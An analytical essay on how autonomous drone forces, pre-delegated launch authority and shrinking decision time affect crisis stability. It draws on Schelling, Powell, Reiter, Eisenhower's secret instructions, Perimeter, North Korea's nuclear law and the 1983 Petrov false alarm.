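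A state that creates risk on purpose is choosing to be the unreliable side. Its drone boats may attack without an order, which to the rival is the same as a government that may attack by mistake. A risk too small to start a war may still frighten the rival into a concession. But if the risk is slightly too large, it gives the rival good reason to strike first, and the owner may then have to strike before the rival does.

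The side less likely to attack by mistake can sometimes help itself by becoming worse at surprise attacks. In one of Schelling's cases, one state has a 60 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and the other a 20 per cent chance. The second state would attack, and both would end up with nothing. If the second state visibly gave up its ability to attack by surprise, it would no longer be tempted to attack, the first state would know this, and both would do better by waiting. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

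Schelling also let the two sides move in turn, with a small chance of a mistaken attack at each move. If that chance is 5 per cent, the cumulative chance of a mistaken attack passes one half after 14 of the opponent's moves. A state that expects the crisis to last that long should attack at the start, even though no single move is very dangerous. An autonomous force that has to stay on patrol for months creates the same problem.

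### When the fears do grow

Real people get nervous. If the burglar's hand shakes, the householder becomes more likely to shoot. The burglar sees this, and his hand shakes more. Fear changes the probability that each man fires, rather than helping him choose the better of two options, and each man's fear can increase the other's.

Schelling showed that a warning system can have the same effect even on calm governments. A radar operator may mistake an incoming bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber. For a given radar, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will want to miss fewer bombers, so it will react to weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack after mistaking a seagull for a bomber. Its rival then has more to fear, so it also reacts to weaker evidence.

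Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that when one side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, the other's rises by half a point. An initial increase of 3 points on one side then grows to 4. If the response is nine-tenths of a point instead, the same increase grows to nearly 16. If it is a full point or more, the increases never settle. A side may react less if it sees that its rival has become harder to surprise, since an attack based on a false alarm would then go worse for the attacker.

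Both governments would usually be safer if they agreed to demand better evidence before firing. Schelling doubted that they could enforce such an agreement, because it would govern a decision rule, which outsiders cannot see. With autonomous forces, the rule might be a software threshold for how sure a drone must be that a radar signal means an attack before it fires. An inspector could count the drones without learning the threshold, and the owner could change it overnight.

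Schelling thought better equipment was a more promising remedy because it could reduce both kinds of error. A rich state might even pay to improve its rival's warning system. But he warned that some improvements make reacting quickly more attractive and so lead to more false alarms.

### Accidents and the decisions that follow them

Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident matters because of what a government does in the next few minutes, which depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. After an unexplained explosion, a government compares starting a war with suffering a worse one that may already be on its way, rather than with having no war, as it would in peacetime.

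A threat that works in the first situation can therefore fail in the second. The more damage a state could do by striking first, the more its rival fears waiting. Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack without needing a warning, because their owner could take time to find out what had happened, and the rival, knowing this, could be calmer too.

He also distinguished forces that are prone to accidents from forces that are prone to *accidental war*. Bombers that are always in the air may crash more often than bombers on a runway, but an enemy cannot catch them on the ground, so nobody has to launch them in a hurry. By this reasoning, armed submersibles spread across an ocean could be safer in a crisis than drone boats tied up in one harbour, even if the submersibles break down more. The distinction is less useful when the accident is itself an attack. If a malfunctioning submersible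 sinks a rival's cruiser, the rival has much less reason to assume that nothing hostile has happened than it would after a bomber crash.

Ending a crisis can be dangerous too. When both sides are on high alert, the one that relaxes first is exposed until the other follows. Schelling suggested that they plan in advance how to relax in step, perhaps with observers to confirm it. A side that could not control its boats could not follow such a plan, because it could not promise when they would stand down.

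Schelling's advice on making crises safer is hard to reconcile with his advice on threats. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), the historian Francis Gavin notes that Schelling was working on both at the same time. During the Berlin crisis in July 1961, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling argued that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", not to win the battle. Paul Nitze, later the deputy secretary of defense, thought the idea led directly to preemption. If one side used three weapons to send a message, the other might use six, and the first might reply with twelve. Eventually one side would stop sending messages and take the advantages of a first strike.

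### When each side has to guess what the other sees

In Schelling's basic model, both governments know exactly how likely each is to attack by mistake. Real governments must estimate this, and one may think a situation is safe while the other doesn't. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) studies what happens when two sides have slightly different views of how much peace is worth.

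A side can have two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what it would gain by attacking an opponent that was going to stay peaceful. The preemptive motive is the losses it would avoid by attacking instead of waiting if the opponent was going to attack. When both sides have the same information, peace can last as long as neither has a predatory motive. When their information differs, the preemptive motive matters as well, even if each side's information is almost perfect. Each has to consider that the other may have seen something slightly more alarming, and that the other may be wondering the same thing.

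For two equal sides, peace can last if each would lose more by attacking a peaceful opponent than it would save by attacking a hostile one. In the earlier example, with a 10 per cent chance of uncontrolled escalation, peace has an expected loss of 10 and striking first costs 60. Attacking a peaceful opponent therefore makes a state worse off by 50. Attacking a hostile one saves it 40, the difference between 100 and 60. Peace can last, but not by much. If the chance of uncontrolled escalation rises to 20 per cent, the two figures are equal, and any further rise leads to war. A state that was certain of its rival's restraint would tolerate three times that risk, or 60 per cent. (Chassang and Padro i Miquel model a long relationship, so applying their condition to one crisis is a simplification.)

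In their model, weapons that make war worse for everyone can also make it more likely. Suppose that new drones raise the loss from striking first from 60 to 70 and the loss from being struck from 100 to 140, while the expected loss from peace stays at 10. Attacking a peaceful opponent now leaves a state worse off by 60, which should discourage aggression. But attacking a hostile one saves it 70, and because this saving is larger, peace breaks down.

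Chassang and Padro i Miquel expect very destructive weapons to keep the peace, because after a nuclear war it hardly matters who fired first. They are more worried about weapons of moderate power, such as the automatic rifles used in civil wars, which can hurt the side that strikes second much more than the side that strikes first. Drone swarms that can wreck an airfield but not a country may belong in this middle group.

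They also find that unequal military strength can help keep the peace, because a much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, while a much weaker one gains little by launching one. This holds only if the weaker side can still do enough damage to deter a deliberate conquest. Outside help can also reduce the fear of being attacked first, even if it arrives late. They had peacekeepers in mind, but spare aircraft and protected shelters should have a similar effect.

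### Powell's objection

In these models, a frightened state can only attack or wait. In Powell's games, a state that expects an attack can also end the crisis by conceding, and it will do so if it would lose less that way than in a war. If it would lose 10 by giving up the reef and 60 by striking first, it would rather give up the reef than strike, however likely an attack seems. Its rival can work this out and so has less reason to fear being struck. The two sides' fears then don't reinforce each other, even though each side would still do better by striking first than second.

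In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Powell defined a large class of games in which the chance of a general nuclear war is exactly zero. He identified four general conditions that together guarantee this result.

The chance of war can be exactly zero only if war cannot start without a decision, so it cannot be zero when an autonomous force can start a war by itself. That alone would not restore the incentive to preempt, since a frightened state could still concede. The greater problem is that conceding may not end the danger. If a chance r of disaster remains afterwards, the expected loss from giving up the reef is 10 + 100r.

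How much this matters depends on how much a state loses by striking first. When striking first means a large war and a loss of 60, giving way remains the better choice until r reaches 50 per cent. Powell's argument therefore still holds between states that would have to fight a major war, even when their forces are fairly hard to control. It is much weaker when a state can remove the danger by sinking a few boats. In the earlier reef example, a remaining risk of only 5 per cent was enough to make the rival attack instead of yielding.

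Powell also assumed only two nuclear superpowers. When he relaxed that assumption, he found that a crisis among M superpowers stays completely stable if states will strike only when they put the probability of war above (M − 1)/M. This threshold is one half for two powers and two-thirds for three.

A rough argument shows why fear of attack can lead to war more easily among three powers than between two. Suppose war is certain and everyone agrees on how likely each power is to start it. With two powers, at least one must think the other has no more than an even chance of going first. If it needs a higher chance than that to justify a strike, it won't strike, so war was not certain after all. With three powers, each has two others to fear, so the limit on that chance rises from one-half to two-thirds.

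A state with a threshold of 0.6 therefore passes Powell's test when there are two powers but not when there are three. An uncontrollable flotilla is somewhat like a third power, but harder to deal with because nobody can deter it or offer it a concession.

### How often states have preempted

Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that mutual fear does not regularly lead to war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and found three that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of June 1967.

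Reiter inferred that fear of an imminent attack is rarely enough to start a war. The attackers in his three cases also had other motives, and he argued that governments often hold back because attacking first would hurt them politically.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure. Of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, it classes 19 to 33 per cent as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The two counts use different rules, but the size of the gap suggests that states have gone to war far more often to avoid a worse future than to avoid an imminent attack. A state may therefore have more to fear while it is building autonomous forces than in any later crisis.

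Even Reiter's three cases are open to dispute. In the familiar account of July 1914, the great powers' war plans depended on speed. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany had to act before it finished, and this urgency led to a war that nobody wanted. This account strongly influenced Schelling's generation. According to Gavin, most historians now think the war resulted from a deliberate political process that railway timetables and weapons did not determine. He considers the historical evidence for accidental war and true surprise attack thin.

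The June 1967 war is a better example of first-strike advantage. In May, Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Both sides had their aircraft on exposed runways, so whoever struck first was likely to win control of the air. On 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack. Fear was not Israel's only motive, since it wanted to reopen the straits and could not keep its reservists mobilised indefinitely.

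First-strike advantages can also contribute to wars that nobody would call preemptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that these advantages rarely outweigh the total losses from a war, but always leave less room for a bargain. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Neither will accept less than 30, so they have 40 left to bargain over. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 60 per cent, each will hold out for 40, which leaves only 20. At 75 per cent, each will hold out for 55, and no division will satisfy both.

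### Whether the record applies to autonomous forces

The small number of preemptive wars is reassuring but consistent with Schelling's basic model, in which fear has no effect until it passes a threshold and then decides the outcome. That model would lead us to expect many quiet crises and a few sudden wars. Fear may also have kept states out of crises altogether. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the chance of conventional war. This could offer some support to those who favour deliberately creating risk, provided that the rival notices the danger before the crisis starts.

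Reiter's explanation is harder to apply to autonomous forces. If governments hold back because firing first would hurt them politically, they may hold back less when the target has no crew, since destroying drones has usually brought a milder response. The historical record is also a count of wars, so it would miss most preemptive attacks on autonomous forces, and these could become common without changing Reiter's count. Iran's destruction of an American surveillance drone in 2019 is not on any list of preemptive wars, and a raid that sank 20 unmanned boats and ended there would not be either.

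The leaders in Reiter's cases also faced forces that other leaders commanded. Many crises probably ended peacefully because each government could call off its forces. Reiter's cases are therefore a fair guide to crises involving autonomous boats with a dependable recall signal, but a poor guide to crises involving boats that nobody can recall.

Leaders may also misjudge the odds, whatever kind of force they face. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) uses imaginary scenarios and psychological research to examine how a leader might come to order a nuclear first strike. Most of the paths it describes involved desperation and fatalism rather than calculation. The most dangerous beliefs were that total war was inevitable and imminent, and that the enemy would almost certainly strike first.

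Davis expected frightened leaders to give too much weight to the best or worst case, but he also noted that people tend to ignore small probabilities. A leader might therefore treat a 10 per cent chance of uncontrolled escalation as zero and feel no pressure from it. If one drone then fired by mistake, the same leader might conclude that the war had started. The leader's estimate would jump from well below 0.56 to well above it, leaving no time for the threat to produce a concession.

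## Pre-delegation as the rival's answer

Instead of attacking the drone boats, waiting or giving up the reef, a rival that fears them can pre-delegate. This means giving its commanders or machines authority in advance to use force under stated conditions, so that its forces can fight even if its leaders are dead or out of contact. A government can do this by signing an order. But both sides then have forces that their leaders may be unable to stop.

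### How a government gets there

Pre-delegation usually starts with fear of a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, can now track targets that once survived by moving, including mobile missiles and groups of leaders. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is less sure. He points out that a missile launcher may have moved by the time a strike arrives, and that a disarming attack would have to track and hit launchers across a whole country at once.

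Even if Horowitz is right, the fear may persist. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, observe that a tracking system only has to look capable to be destabilising. A government cannot safely test whether it would survive such an attack, so it may plan for the worst.

A rival that pre-delegates authority to fire has to set the conditions for using it. It might tell a frigate captain to fire on any approaching drone boat if he has not been able to reach headquarters for ten minutes. Looser conditions make it more certain that he will respond to a real attack, but also more likely that he will fire by mistake.

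Requiring two conditions is safer than requiring one, though not always by much. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 5 per cent chance of a false report of attack and a 10 per cent chance that a commander loses contact with the capital. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is only 0.5 per cent. But one malfunctioning drone could cause both by crashing into a radio mast. If half of all false reports came with a loss of contact, the chance of both would be 2.5 per cent, five times as high.

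Leaders can withdraw a pre-delegation order only from people they can still reach, and they wrote it for the case in which they can't reach them. The other side may also notice the change if it sees crews moving warheads to launchers or dispersing missiles, but it would see the same activity if the rival were preparing to attack.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or an officer acting alone. Many measures that help with one aim hurt the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the president stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one if the president is dead. Feaver called command systems that favour "never" assertive and those that favour "always" delegative.

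Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival sees a 10 per cent chance of a decapitation strike during the crisis. If it announces that its commanders can retaliate without orders, that chance falls to 4 per cent, but there is now a 3 per cent chance that one of them fires by mistake. The total risk of disaster falls from 10 per cent to about 6.9 per cent, so the rival might accept the trade. It gains as long as the chance of a mistaken launch stays below about 6 per cent.

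If the rival delegates in secret, the enemy has no new reason to hold back, so the chance of a strike stays at 10 per cent and the total risk rises to 12.7 per cent. A government might still delegate in secret so that it can retaliate if deterrence fails.

### Eisenhower's secret instructions

The United States secretly gave some military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the orders after an eight-year effort to have them declassified. In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. He signed a broader authorisation in May 1957, and officials then spent more than two years drafting detailed instructions for a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic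 Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

Documents published by the National Security Archive, the research group where Burr works, show how the permitted response varied with the attack:

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers are approaching, or submarines are about to fire missiles at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or at sea, without consulting the president |
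| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States, and nobody can reach the president | Order an attack on Soviet territory (head of Strategic Air Command) |
| Soviet forces attack American forces overseas, and the commander cannot reach the president or must act at once to avoid catastrophic defeat | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States is also under attack |

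In the last two cases the commander had to make every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" to consult the president. The authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The version for Atlantic Command, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to warn the crews of retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, although a ballistic missile could not have been recalled after launch.

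Eisenhower worried that pre-delegation could lead to unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. He told officials in June 1958 that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want the top commanders passing it down without his approval. He repeatedly tightened the wording and asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders to make sure they all understood it the same way.

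Even so, the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-led armies had used only conventional weapons to overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander there could have started a nuclear war. Burr thinks Eisenhower could tolerate the risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to make decisions that would destroy their own country.

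That reasoning assumes someone decides to attack. If a drone swarm mistakenly attacked an American fleet while communications were down, the fleet's commander could find conditions like Eisenhower's met even though no enemy leader had chosen war.

Secrecy also limited what the policy could achieve. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that a leak would lead allies to restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. President Johnson approved essentially the same instructions in March 1964, then denied during that year's election campaign that any such authority existed. He did not correct the record, though his national security adviser urged him to make a statement. The first published reference to the instructions seems to date from 1983. The instructions could have helped the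 United States retaliate, but they could discourage a Soviet first strike only if Soviet leaders had guessed or learned of them.

No commander ever used the authority. This is mildly reassuring about delegation to a handful of senior generals, but we can infer little from it about delegation to hundreds of junior officers or to software.

### What Perimeter did, and what remains disputed

The Soviet Perimeter system handled the same problem with more automation. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the system could pass launch authority to an official in a bunker. Horowitz's own article, which draws partly on interviews with former Soviet officials, describes it differently. In that account, the system would notify the General Staff after detecting an attack. If no answer came, it would transfer authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch.

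Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It matters who received launch authority, because an official alone in a bunker might decide that the sensors were wrong, while a missile commander who received both the authority and an order to use it would have less reason to hesitate. The American system for sending launch orders was partly similar, in that a person had to activate it but it then delivered the order automatically.

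Perimeter also suggests that leaders can check a warning before they launch if they trust that retaliation will follow their deaths. The earlier calculation left out this benefit, which does not depend on the enemy knowing about the system. Even secret delegation could therefore make a crisis safer if it stopped a frightened government from firing early.

### North Korea's law and its new constitution

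North Korea has publicly announced a law, passed in September 2022, under which a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance if an enemy attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike, which South Korea and the United States have simulated in joint exercises.

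The law gives people a role in a launch, although the word "automatically" suggests a machine. A command organisation whose members Kim Jong Un appoints is to help him make and carry out the decision. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares five ways in which Kim could arrange for a launch if he were dead or cut off, and concludes that the law is closest to a prepared order. Kim would decide the targets in advance, and if an attack removed him from command, officers would send out his order, with nobody expected to reconsider it.

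The alternatives to a prepared order carry political risks for Kim. A named successor could end a war, but might choose survival over revenge or become a threat to him in peacetime. Giving generals discretion would require trust that Kim has rarely shown, since he has replaced senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did. A prepared order avoids these problems but fails if it never reaches the missile crews. If Kim doubted that it would get through, he would have more reason to use his weapons before he lost them.

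In March 2026 North Korea revised its constitution. Under the new Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission and may delegate to the state nuclear command organisation the authority to use them. South Korea released the text in May. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reported that North Korea itself published it in November.

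Analysts disagree about how much this changes. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation, and suggests that Kim may want missiles scattered in remote areas to remain usable after they lose contact. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the constitutional article very probably only publicises existing plans, and that the 2022 law already included devolved authority. That is hard to reconcile with the site's 2022 analysis, which found no sign that the law was intended to pass launch authority to a successor.

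Article 89 permits delegation but does not require it. Fox News reported that an updated provision orders an automatic strike, but the words it quoted closely match the 2022 law, not Article 89.

If Kim delegates only once a crisis has begun, an enemy that is considering killing him has a reason to do it before he signs. Suppose a strike on his headquarters has a 95 per cent chance of preventing retaliation before he delegates, but only a 50 per cent chance afterwards. With the losses from the reef example, the enemy's expected loss from attacking rises from 7 to 52 once Kim's commanders have the authority. Permanent delegation would remove this incentive to strike early, but officers would then hold the authority in peacetime too.

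The Institute for the Study of War warns that North Korea might become more provocative if it believed its enemies could no longer disable its nuclear forces. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* argues that the automatic clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. Both could be right, since a leader who feels safer may start more crises in which the clause could be triggered.

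### Iran's forces after the loss of their leaders

Iran is a recent example with conventional weapons. An American and Israeli air campaign that began on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards. According to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, the Guards gave junior ranks more power to respond, a step they had prepared for over years. The National (2026) traces the "mosaic" doctrine, under which dispersed forces fight a war of attrition, to the mid-2000s.

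On 1 March, Al Jazeera's interviewer pressed Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about attacks on Gulf states that had acted as intermediaries for Iran. Araghchi replied that what happened in Oman, which had recently mediated nuclear talks, "was not our choice". He said that military units were isolated and following general instructions "given to them in advance" (Arab Times, *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026).

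Araghchi had an obvious motive to blame the units. On the same day, he praised decentralised defence for letting Iran decide when and how the war would end, which is hard to reconcile with having lost control of the units. But if his account of the attack on Oman was accurate, delegation kept Iran's forces fighting but also led them to attack a country whose help Iran needed. Iranian state media had publicly described the doctrine, but it did not prevent the air campaign. A nuclear version of the doctrine might deter more strongly, because the retaliation would be much worse.

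### Whether faster wars will lead more states to delegate

Horowitz describes how autonomous conventional forces could spread launch on warning and pre-delegation. Militaries want AI partly so that they can act faster than their opponents. A nuclear-armed state facing a faster opponent may fear losing a conventional war, or its leaders, before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. That fear gives it a reason to adopt either practice.

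Horowitz thinks that how far a state goes with automation will depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that expects its submarines to survive can wait. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits this pattern, since Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces. Geist and Lohn discuss one such weapon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would cross the ocean and navigate autonomously past defences to the American coast. They treat it as a warning that states whose deterrent seems threatened may turn to unfamiliar and less stable weapons.

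Horowitz also explains why this might not happen. Leaders generally avoid committing themselves in advance, because they want to control whether a war escalates. Militaries want their weapons to work and are reluctant to rely on software they cannot fully test. Their plans for using nuclear weapons often already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that time is short, so a faster defeat might not change much. Horowitz allows an exception when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. A drone swarm that knocked out a shared radio station could endanger a nuclear force that the attacker did not mean to target.

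He does not think there is enough evidence yet to settle the matter, and the American case supports both arguments. Eisenhower disliked giving up control but delegated it to a few commanders under limited conditions. He approved the instructions before the first American ballistic-missile submarine went on patrol, which fits the argument about second-strike capability. But Johnson approved them again when many such submarines were in service. Once a government has delegated, greater confidence in its second-strike capability may not be enough to make it take back control.

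A leader who dislikes delegating may also turn to machines. Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their soldiers and may see algorithms as a way to keep control of decisions. A leader like Kim might refuse to let a general decide but accept a program that carries out his own instructions. He would still be committing himself to those instructions, because he could not change them if he were cut off from the program.

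### A second force outside control

Suppose the rival at the reef tells its coastal missile batteries to fire on the boats' home port if an attack cuts them off from the capital. The boats' owner then gains less by killing the rival's leaders, because the batteries can fire without their orders. It also has no more reason than before to strike the batteries early, unless it can destroy them all, because any that survive may fire.

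However, the total danger grows. If the boats have a 10 per cent chance of escalating out of control and the batteries have a separate 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one does is 14.5 per cent. The two forces can also trigger each other. Suppose there is a further 5 per cent chance of a minor incident, such as a boat damaging a radio mast, that the rival's leaders would have let pass but that the batteries would misclassify as an attack. The total chance of escalation rises to nearly 19 per cent.

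Pre-delegation also makes the crisis harder to end. The rival's leaders may agree to give up the reef while a battery that has not received word is still under orders to fire if certain conditions are met. The boats' owner would then doubt whether a settlement would make it safe, just as its boats made the rival doubt this. That doubt might lead it to back down sooner, or to try to disable the batteries and trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

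The wording of the order can reduce these dangers. A single drone is less likely to start a war if the order requires clear evidence of a large attack and ends the delegated authority when contact returns. But these limits also make it easier for an enemy to launch a limited attack that stays below the threshold.

### What the pledges of human control cover

Several governments have ruled out the most automated form of pre-delegation. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the agreement with China a valuable first step but say much work remains.

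In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026), Daryl Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. But governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account, and the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. Kimball wants a formal, ideally binding, commitment and technical "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

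Even a binding promise of human control might allow most pre-delegation, because a general acting on advance orders is a human. Eisenhower's instructions would have complied, and Perimeter might have too, if a person made the final decision. North Korea's prepared order is a harder case, since the officers who would send it might have no authority to refuse. The pledges also do not cover conventionally armed drone boats, even though an attack by them could trigger a nuclear order held by a human.

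Horowitz thinks an agreement on human control over launch decisions could still make it less likely that a software error starts a nuclear war. He warns that states with less secure second-strike forces may be less willing to sign one, especially if they fear losing their leaders to an attack at machine speed.

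## Lost decision time and what it does to judgement

A pledge that a human will make the launch decision is worth little if that human has no time to think. Decision time is what leaders have left for judging and choosing once the other steps have used their share of the warning:

decision time = warning time − (detection + assessment + reporting + execution).

Warning time runs from the launch of an attack until it lands. Detection means noticing the launch, assessment means working out what it is, and reporting means telling someone authorized to decide on a response. Execution means carrying out that decision, including sending the order and firing.

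### Working out the minutes

Altmann and Sauer put the flight time of nuclear missiles at 10 to 30 minutes. The table covers a state that wants to launch on warning, and combines that range with assumed figures for the other steps.

| | 30-minute flight | 20-minute flight | 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reporting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | 8 | 8 | 8 |
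| **Decision time** | **12** | **2** | **none (8 minutes short)** |

The steps other than the decision take 18 minutes regardless of flight time, so any cut in flight time comes entirely out of the time left to decide. Cutting the flight from 30 minutes to 20 reduces decision time from 12 minutes to 2. The fastest missile arrives in under 18 minutes, so even a leader who decided instantly would be too late.

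The same calculation applies at the reef. If a frigate's radar detects the drone boats ten nautical miles away and they approach at 40 knots, they arrive in 15 minutes. If the other steps take 11 minutes, the government has four minutes to decide whether the frigate should fire.

Fast autonomous forces shorten warning time. At 60 knots the boats would arrive in ten minutes, leaving the government no time to decide. The problem is worse once both sides' machines start responding to each other, because a battle might be over before news of it reaches the capital. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes a fear, common to Chinese and American writers, that combat will become too fast for people to control. The small mistakes that occur in any military operation could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone could intervene, and the war would be harder to end.

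**Fear of an early strike** shortens the time leaders have to decide, even if the missiles are no faster. Suppose leaders facing a 30-minute flight believe that the first few warheads will hit the capital and its transmitters eight minutes before the rest arrive. They must get their order out before those first warheads hit, which cuts their decision time from 12 minutes to four even if the belief is wrong.

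When a rival authorizes its commanders in advance to fire, the other government has less time to decide. If the rival's frigate captain may fire on any approaching boat after ten minutes without contact with headquarters, and one of the other government's autonomous boats malfunctions and cuts that contact, that government has ten minutes to prevent a battle. If it needs five to find out what happened and three to get a recall order to the boats, its leaders have two minutes to decide. The same authorization may give the rival's own leaders more time, much as the Perimeter retaliation system may have given Soviet leaders time to check a warning.

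### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes the warning received by Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an attack. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave its warning the highest level of confidence. Petrov later said he had a funny feeling in his gut and thought the odds of a real attack were 50/50. He correctly reported a malfunction.

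Petrov made his judgement during the assessment step, so the leaders' decision time never began. If he had reported an attack, they would have had only a few minutes to question an alarming message.

More time would have allowed a second check. A satellite can detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but a ground radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. Suppose the radar detects a real attack 95 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. An officer who had put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent should lower it to about 5 per cent if the radar shows nothing.

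The radar check would matter even more for an officer who trusted the siren more than Petrov did. In the earlier example of mutual fear, a state should strike first once it puts the chance of being attacked above 60 per cent. An officer who began at 70 per cent would be above that threshold before the check and at about 11 per cent after it. If the deadline came before the radar could see anything, the officer would have to decide at 70 per cent, which favours striking first.

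Petrov's case alone can't show that a human in the chain makes it safe, though it is often cited as proof. The operators of American Patriot missile batteries also had the final say during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and they shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues call this automation bias, the habit of surrendering one's judgement to a machine. Army investigators found that it was widespread among Patriot crews at the time.

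### What the lost minutes were for

Losing decision time leaves fewer minutes for catching false alarms. Suppose that each check takes three minutes and catches 80 per cent of the false alarms that reach it. With 12 minutes, there is time for four checks, and about one false alarm in 600 gets through. With four minutes, there is time for one check, and one in five gets through. With two minutes, there is no time for a check, so every false alarm gets through. These figures hold only if the checks are independent, and a second analyst who looks at the same satellite picture may well make the same mistake as the first.

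A false alarm can also start with a document. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Somebody had used AI to produce the report, and the military began making plans in response to it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Ships move slowly enough that officers have time to question such a report, but they would not have that time if it concerned a missile.

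Time also lets leaders consult more people. Recordings of Kennedy's meetings with his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis run to 43 hours. In 12 minutes a leader might hear from two or three people, probably military officers already on duty. There would be no time to find a diplomat who knew that the other side was about to make an offer.

The offer itself may also come too late. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each minute that the boats' owner backs down. The chance that it does so is 46 per cent over 12 minutes but only about 10 per cent over two. In the reef model, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster, cutting the rival's time from 12 minutes to two raises its expected loss if it waits from 7.3 to 10.8. It would lose 10 by yielding, so it should stop waiting. If a strike has a 94 per cent chance of success, the expected loss from striking is 8, so the rival strikes. At 90 per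 cent, it yields. Taking away a rival's time therefore has much the same effect as raising the risk of disaster. It rules out waiting, but the rival may strike rather than yield.

### A wargame with machines on both sides

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports the results of a RAND wargame that explored how autonomous forces might affect a conventional conflict. The players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment, which was something like creating risk on purpose. The speed of the same systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

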